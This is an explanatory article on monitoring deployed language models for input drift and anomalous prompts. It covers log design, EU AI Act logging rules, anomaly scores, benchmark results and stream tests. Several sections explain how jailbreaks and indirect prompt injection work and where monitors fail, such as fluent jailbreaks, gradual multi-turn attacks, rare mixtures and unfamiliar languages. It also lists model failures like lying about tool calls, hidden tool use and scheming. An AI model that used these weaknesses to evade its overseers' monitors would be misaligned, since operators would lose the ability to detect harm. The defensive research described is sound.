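# Anomalous prompts as early warnings: monitoring deployed language models for drift and safety failures

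## What drift, anomaly and early warning mean for a deployed model

A large language model is a program that takes a text and generates a continuation of it. A company that uses such a model, as a public chat service or inside its own software, is the model's operator, and the texts that people send to the model are prompts. Operators usually log prompts and responses, and many also run a safety classifier, a separate model that scores prompts or responses for harm. An operator may check these records for drift, which is a change over time in the traffic or the model, and for anomalies, which are prompts very unlike the ordinary ones. Much of this work is done in the hope that unusual entries will appear in the log before a safety failure, meaning an output or action of the system that causes or enables harm its operator meant to prevent.

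A hypothetical chat service receives a million prompts a day. On Monday its classifier flags 0.4% of them, the usual share, and by Sunday it flags 0.9%. At least four explanations fit. A university may have bought accounts for its pharmacology students, who ask about fatal doses for their course. Someone may have posted a jailbreak online (a prompt written to make the model break its safety rules), and thousands of people are trying it. The operator may have switched to a stricter classifier, with no change in the users or the model. Or the operator may have switched to a model that refuses more often, so users rephrase and resend refused questions, and one question produces five flagged prompts instead of one.

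Only the jailbreak involves people with bad intentions, and even there the rise in flags leaves open whether the jailbreak works.

### Three kinds of change

A little notation keeps these explanations apart. Let x be a prompt and y a response. Three quantities determine how often the service does harm:

- p(x), how often each prompt arrives;
- p(y | x), how likely the model is to answer prompt x with response y;
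- p(harm | x, y), how likely that response to that prompt is to cause or enable harm.

The overall rate of harm is the product of the three, summed over all prompts and responses:

P(harm) = Σₓ p(x) Σᵧ p(y | x) p(harm | x, y)

Input drift is a change in p(x) over time. The pharmacology students and the people with the jailbreak both cause it. An anomalous prompt is a single x that is far from a reference set of ordinary prompts by some stated measure. It need not be harmful, and a stream can drift a long way without containing any anomalous prompts.

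Model change is a change in p(y | x), meaning that the system answers the same prompt differently than before. New weights (the numbers that training sets inside the model) can cause it, and so can fine-tuning, further training on a smaller set of examples. An operator can also cause it without touching the weights, by rewriting the system prompt (the standing instructions placed before every conversation) or connecting new tools. One odd answer is weak evidence of model change, because p(y | x) is a distribution and most deployed models give varying answers to the same prompt even when nobody has changed anything.

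The remaining term, p(harm | x, y), can change even when the users and the model do not. Suppose a regulator halves the recommended dose of a drug. The model keeps giving the old dose in answer to the same question, and that answer is now dangerous. A change in the law can also change what an operator must treat as a failure. In July 2026 the European Union amended the AI Act, its general law on AI, to prohibit systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, from 2 December 2026. An image service that had tolerated such images will have to count them as failures from that date.

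The formula does not include the stricter classifier. That classifier changes how much harm is measured, not how much occurs, so a monitor built on classifier scores needs a record of which classifier produced them.

People use "model drift" loosely for all of this. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses "data drift" for shifts in inputs, but also treats "performance degradation and drift" as one problem. It quotes a practitioner who uses "interpretive drift" for when users change their behaviour because they use the system. In *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026), "policy drift" is something an attacker can cause by tampering with fine-tuning data.

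A model with fixed weights can get worse because its inputs can change, and the loose usage is most harmful when it leads people to think otherwise. Suppose that a model fails on 0.01% of ordinary prompts and 2% of hostile ones, and that 0.5% of a million daily prompts are hostile. Ordinary and hostile prompts then each produce about 100 failures a day. If the hostile share rises to 2%, ordinary prompts still produce about 100 failures, but hostile ones produce 400. The daily total rises from about 200 to 500, although p(y | x) has not changed. An engineer who tests the model on a fixed list of prompts will find no difference before and after the change.

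### What one log record holds

Which of these changes an operator can see depends on what the log contains. Suppose that the chat service can also search the web and send e-mail. One record might then look like this:

| Field | Example | Risk signal it can yield |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Thursday, 14:02:31 | A burst of similar prompts within minutes |
| Account | A code number; the user joined on Tuesday | Many flags from one account, or from many new ones |
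| Prompt | A question about the fatal dose of a heart drug | Distance from ordinary prompts |
| Retrieved text | Two web pages | Text in a page that reads like a command to the model |
| Tool calls | One search, completed; one e-mail, blocked | The blocked call |
| Response | The full text of the answer | Harmful content |
| Classifier scores | Prompt 0.82, response 0.11 | A score above the threshold |
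| Refusal | No | A change in the share of refusals |
| Model version | Weights, system prompt and tools in force | None alone; it dates a model change |

A risk signal is any logged quantity that someone thinks is related to harm. The classifier scores, the refusal and the blocked tool call are already risk signals. The operator can get a signal from the time and account only by counting across many records, and from the prompt only by converting its text into a number. User reports are also risk signals, though they are often stored in a different system from the log.

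None of these signals measures harm directly. In the example, the prompt scores high and the response scores low, as one would expect if a student had asked the question and received a sensible answer. A refusal can mean that the model resisted an attack or that it turned away a nurse with a legitimate question. The record does not include what the user later did with the answer. Intent is also hard to infer. Rao and colleagues cite an admission by Clio's developers that the tool, which the AI company Anthropic uses to study its traffic in aggregate, cannot determine what a user meant by a request.

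Retrieved text and tool calls deserve their own fields because the user's words may be the least informative part of the record. Natanzi and Tang distinguish jailbreaking from prompt injection, in which the model or the application treats content under an attacker's control as instructions. In the indirect form, the attacker hides instructions in a web page, document or e-mail that the application later feeds to the model. The user may only have asked for a summary. For such a system, x has to include the retrieved text, or p(x) will look stable while the model's actual input has changed. Natanzi and Tang also point out that text that is harmless in an isolated chatbot can be dangerous in an agent (a model that acts through tools) with permission to write to a database. A score computed from the text alone cannot reflect that difference.

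With such records the operator can start to work out what caused the bad week. If the extra flags come from new accounts that belong to one university, the students are the likely cause. Thousands of near-copies of one prompt from unrelated accounts suggest a shared jailbreak. To check the classifier, the operator can rescore Monday's prompts with Sunday's version. If Monday's share also comes out at 0.9%, the rise is an artefact. If the flags began to climb within an hour of a new model version, mostly from users the model had just refused, the operator should investigate the model. Several of these causes may be present at once, in which case the operator has to estimate how much each contributes.

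All this assumes one complete record per prompt, which many operators do not have. The search tool, the mail tool and the model may run on different servers, perhaps under different companies, each with its own log. Participants in the NIST workshops described logging across such distributed infrastructure as a barrier. Rao and colleagues, citing the literature on multi-agent systems, add that communication delays make it impossible to record every agent's state at the same instant. Privacy is a reason to keep less complete records, because timestamps and activity details can help an outsider identify a user even when the account is only a code number. There are also some records that operators never keep.

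### Why operators monitor, and what the law requires

Deployed models need monitoring mainly because tests before release cover a small and artificial part of what users will do. Rao and colleagues give three purposes for measuring a system after release: to check that it works as expected in real use, to track outputs nobody foresaw, and to find unexpected consequences of putting it in a new setting. Their report, NIST AI 800-4, which NIST's *New Report* announced in March 2026, draws on 87 papers and three workshops that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held in April and May 2025. (The report gives total attendance as over 250, but its figures for the separate workshops, 33, 26 and 157, add up to 216.) Two reviewers sorted participants' remarks and excerpts from the papers into themes. The report is a careful record of what practitioners find difficult, but it contains no measurements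 of how well any monitor performs.

The report divides monitoring into six categories:

- functionality: does the system still work as intended?
- operations: does the service stay up across its infrastructure?
- human factors: are the outputs good, and can people understand what the system does?
- security: where is it open to attack and misuse?
- compliance: does it follow the relevant laws and rules?
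- large-scale impacts: what wider effects does it have on people?

A monitor for anomalous prompts doesn't fit neatly into one category of this scheme. Jailbreaks belong to security, but Rao and colleagues put drift detection under functionality and fragmented logs under operations. In a large company, three separate teams could easily handle these categories, and the week in which flags doubled would concern all of them.

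The workshop participants had more questions about drift than methods for dealing with it. One asked how to tell when a model becomes stale. Others asked whether anyone had established a baseline of normal performance and called for thresholds that would trigger a review. How operators' quick responses affect the measurement of drift deserves more attention. An operator who bans the accounts behind a jailbreak changes p(x), so the next week's traffic can't be cleanly compared with earlier traffic.

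Participants also complained that monitoring methods lack trusted standards, and repeatedly asked for more guidance. The security literature gives more specific advice. Natanzi and Tang match defences to types of attacker. They list abuse monitoring, rate limits and output filters against someone who simply sends prompts and reads the answers, and anomaly detection against an attacker who submits many queries and refines them based on the responses. Their main defences against an attacker who plants instructions in outside content are labels that record where a text came from, filters on retrieval and tight limits on what the model may do. This seems right, because an attacker who makes hundreds of attempts leaves a pattern in the log, while one who plants a single web page may leave no odd user prompts.

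Logging will become a legal requirement for some systems in the European Union. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, high-risk systems must be technically able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The full text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives three uses for the logs: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, supporting the provider's monitoring after sale, and letting the organisations that use the system monitor its operation. It lists minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, including the start and end time of each use, and does not mention prompts or anomaly detection. The aai-institute's *Record keeping*, a practical guide to the Act, offers more concrete advice, recommending that organisations record inputs and outputs, timestamps, expected outputs and changes by users,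 and decide who may read the logs.

The European Commission's *Article 72* also requires providers of high-risk systems to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on performance throughout the system's lifetime, so that they can evaluate whether it still complies with the Act. Whether a chat service counts as high-risk depends on its use, such as in biometrics or the administration of justice (Annex III of the Act), or on a link to products that other EU safety laws already cover (Annex I).

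In July 2026, amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI delayed the start dates. Article 12 now applies from 2 December 2027 to systems under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, attributes the delay partly to difficulties with technical standards. Systems on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, though those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

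Article 72 is in a different chapter, which the Omnibus did not postpone, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. It probably has little practical effect yet, because the rules that define a high-risk system and the requirements against which providers must check compliance both start on the later dates. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for the monitoring plan.

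### Four conditions for an early warning

An operator can satisfy every one of these duties and still have no early warning. Logs that allow investigators to reconstruct a failure afterwards are valuable, but the claim that anomalous prompts warn of failures is stronger, and it holds only if four things are true:

1. The signal appears before the failure.
2. The signal is more common before failures than at other times.
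3. The signal leaves time to act.
4. The operator can tell the signal apart from harmless change.

A signal is early only if the operator could have seen it before the failure. If a company scores its logs overnight, a prompt sent at nine in the morning produces a signal at midnight, which is too late to warn of a failure at noon, even though the prompt appears before the failure in the log.

Accounts written after an incident tend to leave out the required comparison with other times. Someone who searches the log from the week before a failure will nearly always find something odd, but this means little until they have searched some uneventful weeks in the same way.

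The lead time is the interval between an alarm and the failure it warns of, and an operator has to compare it with the time its own response takes. A flag that comes one second before the model answers is early enough for an automatic block but too late for a team that needs three days to retrain a classifier. Some operators cannot make this comparison. A participant in the NIST workshops, for example, found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected".

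A signal can meet the condition on frequency and fail the one on harmless change. Suppose that in 100 weeks of logs, 5 weeks came just before a failure, 20 contained a harmless change such as a new customer or a classifier update, and 75 were quiet. The signal appeared in 4 of the 5, 16 of the 20 and 3 of the 75. It meets the first condition because it was present in 80% of the weeks before failures and only 20% of all other weeks (19 of 95). It fails the second because it was also present in 80% of the weeks with a harmless change. An operator who sees it cannot tell from the signal alone whether it reflects a coming failure or a harmless change. False alarms also multiply as traffic grows.

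Testing any of the four requires a list of failures and their dates, compiled without using the monitor's alarms. Otherwise the test leaves out the failures that the monitor missed. Such lists are scarce. Dolin and colleagues, whom Rao and colleagues cite, observe that reliable labels for what a system got right or wrong after deployment are often late, expensive or unavailable.

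## How a single prompt is scored as unusual

An anomaly score measures how far a new prompt is from the reference set of ordinary prompts. The operator chooses a threshold, often the value that only 1% or 5% of ordinary prompts exceed. The score depends on the reference set as much as on the prompt. A question in Swahili is unusual for a service whose past users all wrote in English but routine for one in Nairobi.

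### Perplexity

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Perplexity condenses these probabilities into one number for a text of N tokens:

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/N) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

A high perplexity means that the model predicted the text badly. If four tokens each have probability 0.25, the perplexity is 4, the same as for a guess among four equally likely tokens. If one of the four has probability 0.0001 instead, the perplexity rises to about 28. A model other than the deployed one can compute the score. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, fine-tuned a language model on harmless conversations for this purpose, so that a high perplexity meant a text was unlike those conversations, not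 just unlike ordinary English.

Researchers proposed perplexity filters in 2023 against attacks such as GCG, a program that searches for a string of tokens, usually gibberish, to append to a harmful request. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* that if such a search optimizes only for a compliant answer, it produces prompts with high perplexity, which are easy to detect. But a jailbreak in fluent prose, such as a request disguised as a scene in a novel, can score as low as an ordinary question, and a harmless list of part numbers can score very high.

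The averaging also hides short anomalies in long texts. If one token with probability 0.0001 appears among 199 tokens with probability 0.25, the perplexity is about 4.2, compared with 4 without it. Feng and colleagues found that perplexity worked well on flattering replies, in which many tokens were improbable, but badly on conversations in which the model lied about a failed function call, because only a few tokens were improbable. An operator could score short windows of text and keep the highest value, but a long harmless prompt contains many windows, and any one of them could look unusual.

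### Distance between text embeddings

An embedding model converts a text into a vector, which is a fixed-length list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings usually get nearby vectors. A simple anomaly score is the distance from the new prompt's vector to its k-th nearest neighbour in the reference set. If k is 3 and the closest reference prompts lie at distances 0.20, 0.31 and 0.35, the score is 0.35. With k above 1, a single unusual entry in the reference set cannot make a strange prompt look normal.

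Embedding distance depends less on exact wording than perplexity does, and it can detect a fluent prompt on an unusual subject. But it is poor at distinguishing prompts that share a subject and differ in purpose. A pharmacology student and a poisoner may ask about the same fatal dose in nearly the same words, and their prompts will have nearly the same embedding.

*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) reports results for embeddings from FLAVA, a general-purpose model that turns text, or text with an image, into 768 numbers. The paper's main measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). On a standard benchmark, nearest-neighbour distance between FLAVA embeddings reached 0.8867. On a harder benchmark with more varied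 harmless inputs, two classifiers that used the same embeddings reached only 0.598 and 0.617. The one with 0.598 caught 97.4% of the attacks but also flagged 72.9% of the harmless inputs. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different methods, but a drop this large suggests that the high score on the standard benchmark came from something other than recognizing attacks.

### Mahalanobis distance on a model's activations

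Activations are the numbers that a model computes in its internal layers while it processes a text. A layer may produce 4,096 of them for each token. The activations at the last token of the prompt are a popular choice, because by then the model has processed the whole prompt but has not begun to answer, and a high score can still stop the answer. For an activation vector z, a detector computes

D(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

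where μ is the mean of the activation vectors in the reference set and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. Suppose that there are only two numbers, with mean (0, 0) and covariance diag(4, 1). The points (4, 0) and (0, 4) are both 4 units from the mean on an ordinary ruler. Their Mahalanobis distances are √(16/4) = 2 and √(16/1) = 4. The second point is more unusual because ordinary prompts vary less in that direction.

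According to *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026), the most telling anomalies appear in directions in which clean inputs hardly vary. The paper's detector measures how activations change from one layer to the next, using only the mean and standard deviation of each dimension and ignoring correlations. This shortcut is practical because a full covariance matrix for 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million distinct entries, which a few hundred reference prompts cannot determine. Other developers pull the estimated matrix towards a simpler one, or first compress the activations to a few hundred numbers. AdaptiveGuard, a guardrail that treats new jailbreaks as anomalies, also uses Mahalanobis distance.

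The measure requires access to the model's internals, which a company that uses a closed model through an API does not have. It also treats the reference set as a single cluster around one centre. If half the ordinary prompts are about cooking and half about programming, a prompt that falls between the two groups, where there are few ordinary prompts, can get the most normal score.

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, tried to fix this by dividing the harmless data into clusters and measuring the distance to the nearest one. They used activations from the end of the model's response, so their scores arrive later than a score for the prompt alone. Averaged over five models with at least 8 billion parameters, AUROC was 0.893 for plain Mahalanobis distance and 0.904 for their best-known variant, FreqMask-KM. The gain is small, and AUROC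 makes both methods look better than they would be in practice. With a threshold that flagged 5% of safe examples, Mahalanobis distance caught between 41% and 64% of the unsafe ones, depending on the model.

### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from the code. Developers train it on harmless prompts, usually represented as embeddings or activations, until it rebuilds them well. The anomaly score of a new input z is the size of the error, ‖z − ẑ‖, where ẑ is the rebuilt version. Because the code is short, the network should learn the patterns common to ordinary prompts and make larger errors on inputs that don't follow them.

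If an autoencoder compresses two coordinates into one number, and its harmless training inputs all lie near the line where the coordinates are equal, it learns to move every input to the nearest point on that line. It rebuilds (3, 3) perfectly but turns (3, −1) into (1, 1), an error of about 2.8. It also rebuilds (100, 100) perfectly, even if no training example was near that point. An input can therefore be very far from all reference prompts and still get a low score if it follows the same regularities, as a harmful request made of familiar parts may.

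JailDAM, a jailbreak detector from 2025, applies this method to embeddings from CLIP, a model that represents images and text in one space. Chen and colleagues tested a version with a separately adjusted autoencoder for each cluster of harmless data. Its average AUROC on the five larger models was 0.909, close to the 0.904 they got with cluster distance, so the choice between distance and reconstruction error mattered little on these data.

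### One-class and supervised detection

The four measures so far use only ordinary or harmless text as training data. This approach, called one-class detection, flags whatever is far from normal. Most safety classifiers are instead supervised detectors, which are trained on labelled examples of both harmless and harmful text and flag whatever resembles the harmful examples.

One-class detection can catch a new attack because it doesn't require knowing in advance what the attack will look like. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) makes a similar point about backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Methods for finding backdoors typically assume that the trigger is a rare word or pattern in the input, while anomaly detection doesn't. For the same reason, one-class detection can also flag harmless prompts that are merely new. If a group of pharmacology students joins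 a chat service one week, a detector trained only on last month's prompts has no basis for distinguishing their questions from a new attack.

Supervised detectors have the opposite problem: they often miss kinds of failure that weren't in their training data. Feng and colleagues trained a safety classifier that caught 90.8% of harmful conversations of the kinds it was trained on, at a threshold that flagged 1% of safe ones. On seven other kinds of failure, its average recall was 38.8%. They then trained one classifier on six of the seven extra kinds and compared it with the pooled flags of classifiers that were each trained on one extra kind. The single classifier caught many more cases of scheming and hidden tool use, but performed about the same on most of the other kinds.

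Labels help a lot, though, when the harms are familiar. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, a simple supervised classifier on the same activations had an AUROC of at least 0.97 on every model. At a false positive rate of 5%, it caught 90% to 96% of unsafe examples on the five larger models, compared with 41% to 64% for Mahalanobis distance. They treat the supervised result as a ceiling because the classifier had labels for unsafe data, which a one-class detector lacks.

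### What happens when the harmless inputs are new

A benchmark can make one-class detection look much easier than it is. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection* shows this for vision-language models, which accept images along with text. In the standard test, a detector learns from 414 harmless examples, 80% of the MM-Vet-v2 collection, and then has to separate the remaining 20% from jailbreaks in three attack collections. Two simple measures, fitted using activations from the middle of the LLaVA model and no attack examples, scored higher than JailDAM, which had an overall AUROC of 0.9550. Mahalanobis distance reached 0.9936, and the distance to the third-nearest neighbour reached 0.9638.

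These results are less impressive than they look, because all the harmless test examples come from MM-Vet-v2, the same collection as the training examples, and none of the attacks do. A detector can score almost perfectly by recognising that collection, without any information about what makes an input harmful.

The researchers then gave JailDAM harmless inputs from other domains, including questions about medical images:

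| Test of JailDAM | Precision | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 0.9491 | 0.9762 | 0.9126 |
| With unseen harmless inputs | 0.5692 | 0.9452 | 0.7057 |

In the original set-up, about 5 of every 100 inputs JailDAM flagged were harmless. That rose to about 43 with the unseen harmless inputs. Recall hardly changed, so JailDAM still caught nearly all the attacks.

Some of the fall in precision would have occurred with any detector, because more harmless inputs create more opportunities for false positives. The fall in AUROC is better evidence, since AUROC does not depend on the number of harmless inputs. Only JailDAM was tested this way, so the table does not show how far the near-perfect scores of the two distance measures would have fallen.

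Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on FreqMask-KM, a distance-based detector, and the result was worse. They added two harmless datasets that were not in its training data, one of everyday sentence completions and one of ordinary requests for help. The detector's AUROC then ranged from 0.265 to 0.750 across six models. On three of them it was below 0.5, meaning the detector tended to rank safe examples, including the new ones, as more unusual than unsafe ones.

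Chen and colleagues recovered most of the lost performance with a few labelled examples. They noticed that new harmless data and unsafe data each gathered in a few clusters, mostly different ones, so they rescaled the scores within each cluster using 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data. This raised the AUROC of FreqMask-KM to between 0.962 and 0.986. This is a good result for an operator who can label a small sample of recent traffic, but the labelled harmless examples came from the same two collections as the test data, so it does not show that the corrected detector would work on harmless data from a third.

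### Contrastive scores

A contrastive score uses harmful examples from the start. It subtracts the distance to the nearest harmful examples from the distance to the nearest harmless ones:

s(x) = D(x, harmless) − D(x, harmful)

The contrastive score is a prompt's distance from the harmless examples minus its distance from the harmful ones, so a positive score means the prompt is closer to the harmful examples. Suppose a one-class detector flags everything more than 5 units from the harmless set. A new kind of medical question lies 6 units from the harmless examples and 9 from the harmful ones. The one-class detector flags it, but the question's contrastive score is −3, so contrastive scoring lets it through. A jailbreak at distances 6 and 2 gets +4. Contrastive scoring can't help with an attack unlike any in the harmful set, which might lie at distances 8 and 11 and also get −3.

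*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection* introduces two detectors, MCD and KCD, that estimate roughly how much more probable an input is under a harmful dataset than under a harmless one. MCD uses the Mahalanobis distance to each dataset, and KCD uses the distance to the 50th-nearest example in each. The test set had equal numbers of harmless and harmful inputs. For one large attack collection, the researchers trained on two families of attack and tested on a third.

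To isolate the effect of the contrast, JailDAM was given a second autoencoder, trained on harmful data, and each input was scored by the difference between the two autoencoders' errors. This raised JailDAM's AUROC from 0.789 to 0.915. Nearly all the improvement came from catching more attacks, 93.4% instead of 70.6%, while the share of harmless inputs flagged fell only from 27.1% to 24.4%. MCD had the highest AUROC, with 0.986 on LLaVA. KCD had the lowest average false positive rate on that model, 10.1%, and caught 94.1% of attacks.

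The improved JailDAM does fairly well using only CLIP embeddings, so the paper seems to go too far when it takes the poor results with FLAVA embeddings as proof that detection needs the protected model's own activations. But the gap between 0.915 and 0.986 is a reason to prefer activations where an operator has them.

Both new detectors, MCD and KCD, also failed in the way the formula predicts. Without training examples, they failed to detect conversations in which the user starts with innocent requests and gradually makes more harmful ones. With 5 to 10 examples, detection improved greatly. An operator could collect that many quickly, but only after someone had noticed the attack by other means.

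### Harmless prompts that merely sound harmful

A request for a bomb-shaped cake recipe is harmless, but its most conspicuous word, "bomb," also appears in harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues call such prompts pseudo-malicious. Unlike the medical images in the earlier test, which were simply unfamiliar, these prompts are close to the harmful examples, so a contrastive score may do no better on them than a one-class score.

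Zhang and colleagues' detector, Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), follows a prompt through all the layers of the model. It uses 800 harmless prompts and 800 openly harmful requests for reference, none of which are jailbreaks. At each layer, MTK sorts these 1,600 prompts by their distance from the new prompt and notes how far down the list the nearest harmless ones appear. If 40 harmful requests are closer than the first harmless prompt, that prompt has rank 41. MTK averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless prompts to reduce noise, which gives one number per layer. For ordinary prompts, these numbers tend to stay low throughout. Jailbreaks tend to start out among the harmful requests and move towards the harmless prompts in later layers, as the jailbreak's disguise takes effect. A standard anomaly detector, trained only on the rank sequences of harmless prompts, then scores the new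 prompt's whole sequence.

Zhang and colleagues set each detector to flag about 5% of ordinary harmless prompts, then tested it on pseudo-malicious prompts from OR-Bench, a collection built to provoke needless refusals. MTK flagged 2% of the pseudo-malicious prompts and caught 95% of the jailbreaks. SelfDefend, which uses a second language model to judge each prompt, caught 99% of the jailbreaks but flagged 55% of the pseudo-malicious prompts. HSF, a classifier on the last layer's activations, flagged 32% of them. Other detectors came much closer to MTK's results. For example, SmoothLLM, which alters the prompt slightly and checks whether the response changes, flagged 4% of the pseudo-malicious prompts and also caught 95% of the jailbreaks.

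Of MTK's 800 harmless reference prompts, 200 also came from OR-Bench, although the paper describes its reference and test data as coming from different datasets. This overlap may be why MTK flagged fewer pseudo-malicious prompts than ordinary ones, even though pseudo-malicious prompts are supposed to be harder. Zhang and colleagues respond that the other detectors gained little when such prompts were added to their training data. SelfDefend's rate of flagging pseudo-malicious prompts fell to 26%, which is still high. The rate for SaP, another detector based on activations, fell from 3% to 1%, but the share of jailbreaks it caught also fell, from 73% to 41%. These results support their claim that MTK's representation itself helps, but they don't show how MTK would do on pseudo-malicious prompts from a source absent from its reference data.

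In a version with images, MTK flagged 1.4% of pseudo-malicious inputs on LLaVA and 7.3% on Qwen-VL, while six other detectors flagged between 11.5% and 44.5%. Here, too, 50 of MTK's 300 harmless references came from the same collection as the test inputs.

### Perplexity and Mahalanobis distance on one benchmark

Most of these papers test one family of detectors on attacks the developers chose themselves. Feng and colleagues built a benchmark called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution) to compare detectors more broadly. Commercial safety classifiers have already been trained on most known kinds of failure, so testing them on those kinds reveals little about how well they detect new ones. Feng and colleagues therefore trained their own classifiers on 85,164 labelled conversations and kept seven kinds of failure out of the training data. They scored whole conversations, including the model's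 replies.

They added the anomaly scores to the classifier's score, using the largest weight that did not reduce recall on familiar harms. They set every threshold so that it flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table gives recall for three of the seven kinds and the average over all seven, for classifiers built on the Gemma 2 9B model. The last column gives the share of harmless conversations flagged after machine translation into Swahili.

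| Method | Jailbreaks | Hidden tool calls | Extreme sycophancy | Average of seven | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety classifier | 46.3% | 2.8% | 49.9% | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| Five classifiers, highest score | 48.4% | 0.2% | 48.2% | 37.1% | 0.0% |
| Classifier + perplexity | 61.1% | 0.1% | 58.6% | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| Classifier + Mahalanobis | 64.7% | 8.5% | 53.8% | 44.8% | 98.4% |
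| Classifier + both | 70.0% | 2.2% | 59.9% | 45.7% | 97.8% |

The anomaly scores helped most with jailbreaks. They raised the average by only about 7 percentage points at most, but in a separate series of models, the best combination at 1.5 billion parameters matched or beat a plain classifier about 20 times larger. Several classifiers together were no better than one, because they tended to make the same mistakes. No method in the table found more than 2% of the conversations in which the model wrote insecure code.

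The Swahili column matters most to an operator. A detector calibrated to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations flagged nearly all of them when they were in Swahili. After Feng and colleagues added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data used to compute the Mahalanobis distance, the share flagged dropped to 7.6%, and average recall stayed at 44.8%.

The formula may explain why so few examples had such a large effect. Suppose that 10,000 English conversations have a standard deviation of only 0.01 in some direction, and that Swahili conversations lie 10 units away in that direction, so their distance is 1,000. Adding 20 of them to the reference set raises the standard deviation to about 0.45, which reduces the distance to about 22. It also brings harmful Swahili conversations closer to normal. MOOD has no test set of harmful Swahili conversations, so we can't tell from the unchanged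 recall whether adding the examples made them easier to miss.

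## How a change in the stream of scores is detected

A threshold on single prompts can miss a large change in traffic. Suppose a chat service flags every prompt its safety classifier scores above 0.5. Last month 2% of prompts scored between 0.3 and 0.5, and this week 12% do. None of the extra prompts is flagged, and none would look odd to a reviewer, since prompts with such scores arrived every day last month too. The operator can see the change only by comparing this week's scores as a group with last month's.

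Statisticians call this comparison a two-sample test. It gives the probability that two groups drawn from the same distribution would differ by at least as much as these two do. If that probability is very small, the distribution has probably changed.

Much of the current work on monitoring builds on *Failing Loudly*, in which Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared ways of running such tests on images. An image, like a prompt, has too many dimensions to compare directly, so they first reduced each image to a few numbers. Using the outputs of an ordinary image classifier as those numbers worked best overall. This is convenient for operators of language models, who often already log classifier scores.

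Changes were harder to detect when they affected fewer images. When an artificial change affected half of the images, the best method detected 53% of the changes in samples of 100 images and 85% in samples of 10,000. When it affected a tenth of them, the method detected 25% and 66%. Rabanser and colleagues suggested that methods for finding single unusual inputs might work better when a change affects few inputs. Their tests mostly compare whole distributions and cannot show whether any one input is unusual, so an operator has reason to run both kinds of monitor. The researchers left text and continuous streams to later work.

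### The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Let F_ref(s) be the share of scores in the reference window that are at or below s, and let F_w(s) be the same share among the latest w scores. Then

D = maxₛ |F_w(s) − F_ref(s)|

Suppose that 90% of the reference scores are at or below 0.1 and 98% are at or below 0.5. Among the latest 100 prompts, the shares are 72% and 91%. The gap is 0.18 at a score of 0.1 and 0.07 at a score of 0.5. If no other score gives a larger gap, D is 0.18. The monitor uses a sliding window, so when the next prompt arrives, it drops the oldest of the 100 scores, adds the new one and computes D again.

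The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, which suits safety classifiers because most of their scores lie close to 0. It does not show whether scores rose or fell, so the operator has to compare the two distributions after an alarm.

The threshold for D is hard to choose because the monitor computes D after every prompt. When two sets of 100 scores come from the same distribution, D exceeds about 0.19 in only 5% of single comparisons, but it is more likely to exceed that value at least once over many comparisons. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) instead set the threshold by experiment, running the monitor on 50 streams of harmless prompts without any change and taking the 97th percentile of the highest D from each stream.

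KS is poor at detecting rare changes. If a share ε of the window comes from a different distribution G and the rest is ordinary, then F_w = (1 − ε)F_ref + εG, apart from random variation. The gap at any score is therefore ε|F_ref − G|, which cannot exceed ε. A mixing rate of 5% produces a gap of at most 0.05, however extreme the new prompts are. With a threshold near 0.19, the monitor will raise an alarm only if random variation adds at least about 0.14.

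### Maximum mean discrepancy on embeddings

KS uses one number per prompt. If a new group of users asks about a new subject and the classifier gives their questions the same low scores as everyone else's, D stays where it was. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect such a change because it compares the prompts' embeddings. It relies on a measure of similarity between two vectors,

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²)

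which is 1 for identical vectors and close to 0 for distant ones. The constant σ sets what counts as distant, and a common choice is the median distance between the vectors. The discrepancy is

MMD² = (average similarity within the window) + (average similarity within the reference) − 2 × (average similarity between the two)

If both groups come from one distribution, the three averages are about equal and MMD² is near 0. If the averages are 0.60 within the window, 0.55 within the reference and 0.40 between them, MMD² is 0.60 + 0.55 − 2 × 0.40 = 0.35. To judge whether a value is high, the operator can shuffle the vectors into two new groups, compute MMD² again, and repeat this a thousand times. The original value is significant at the 5% level if it is higher than 95% of the shuffled values.

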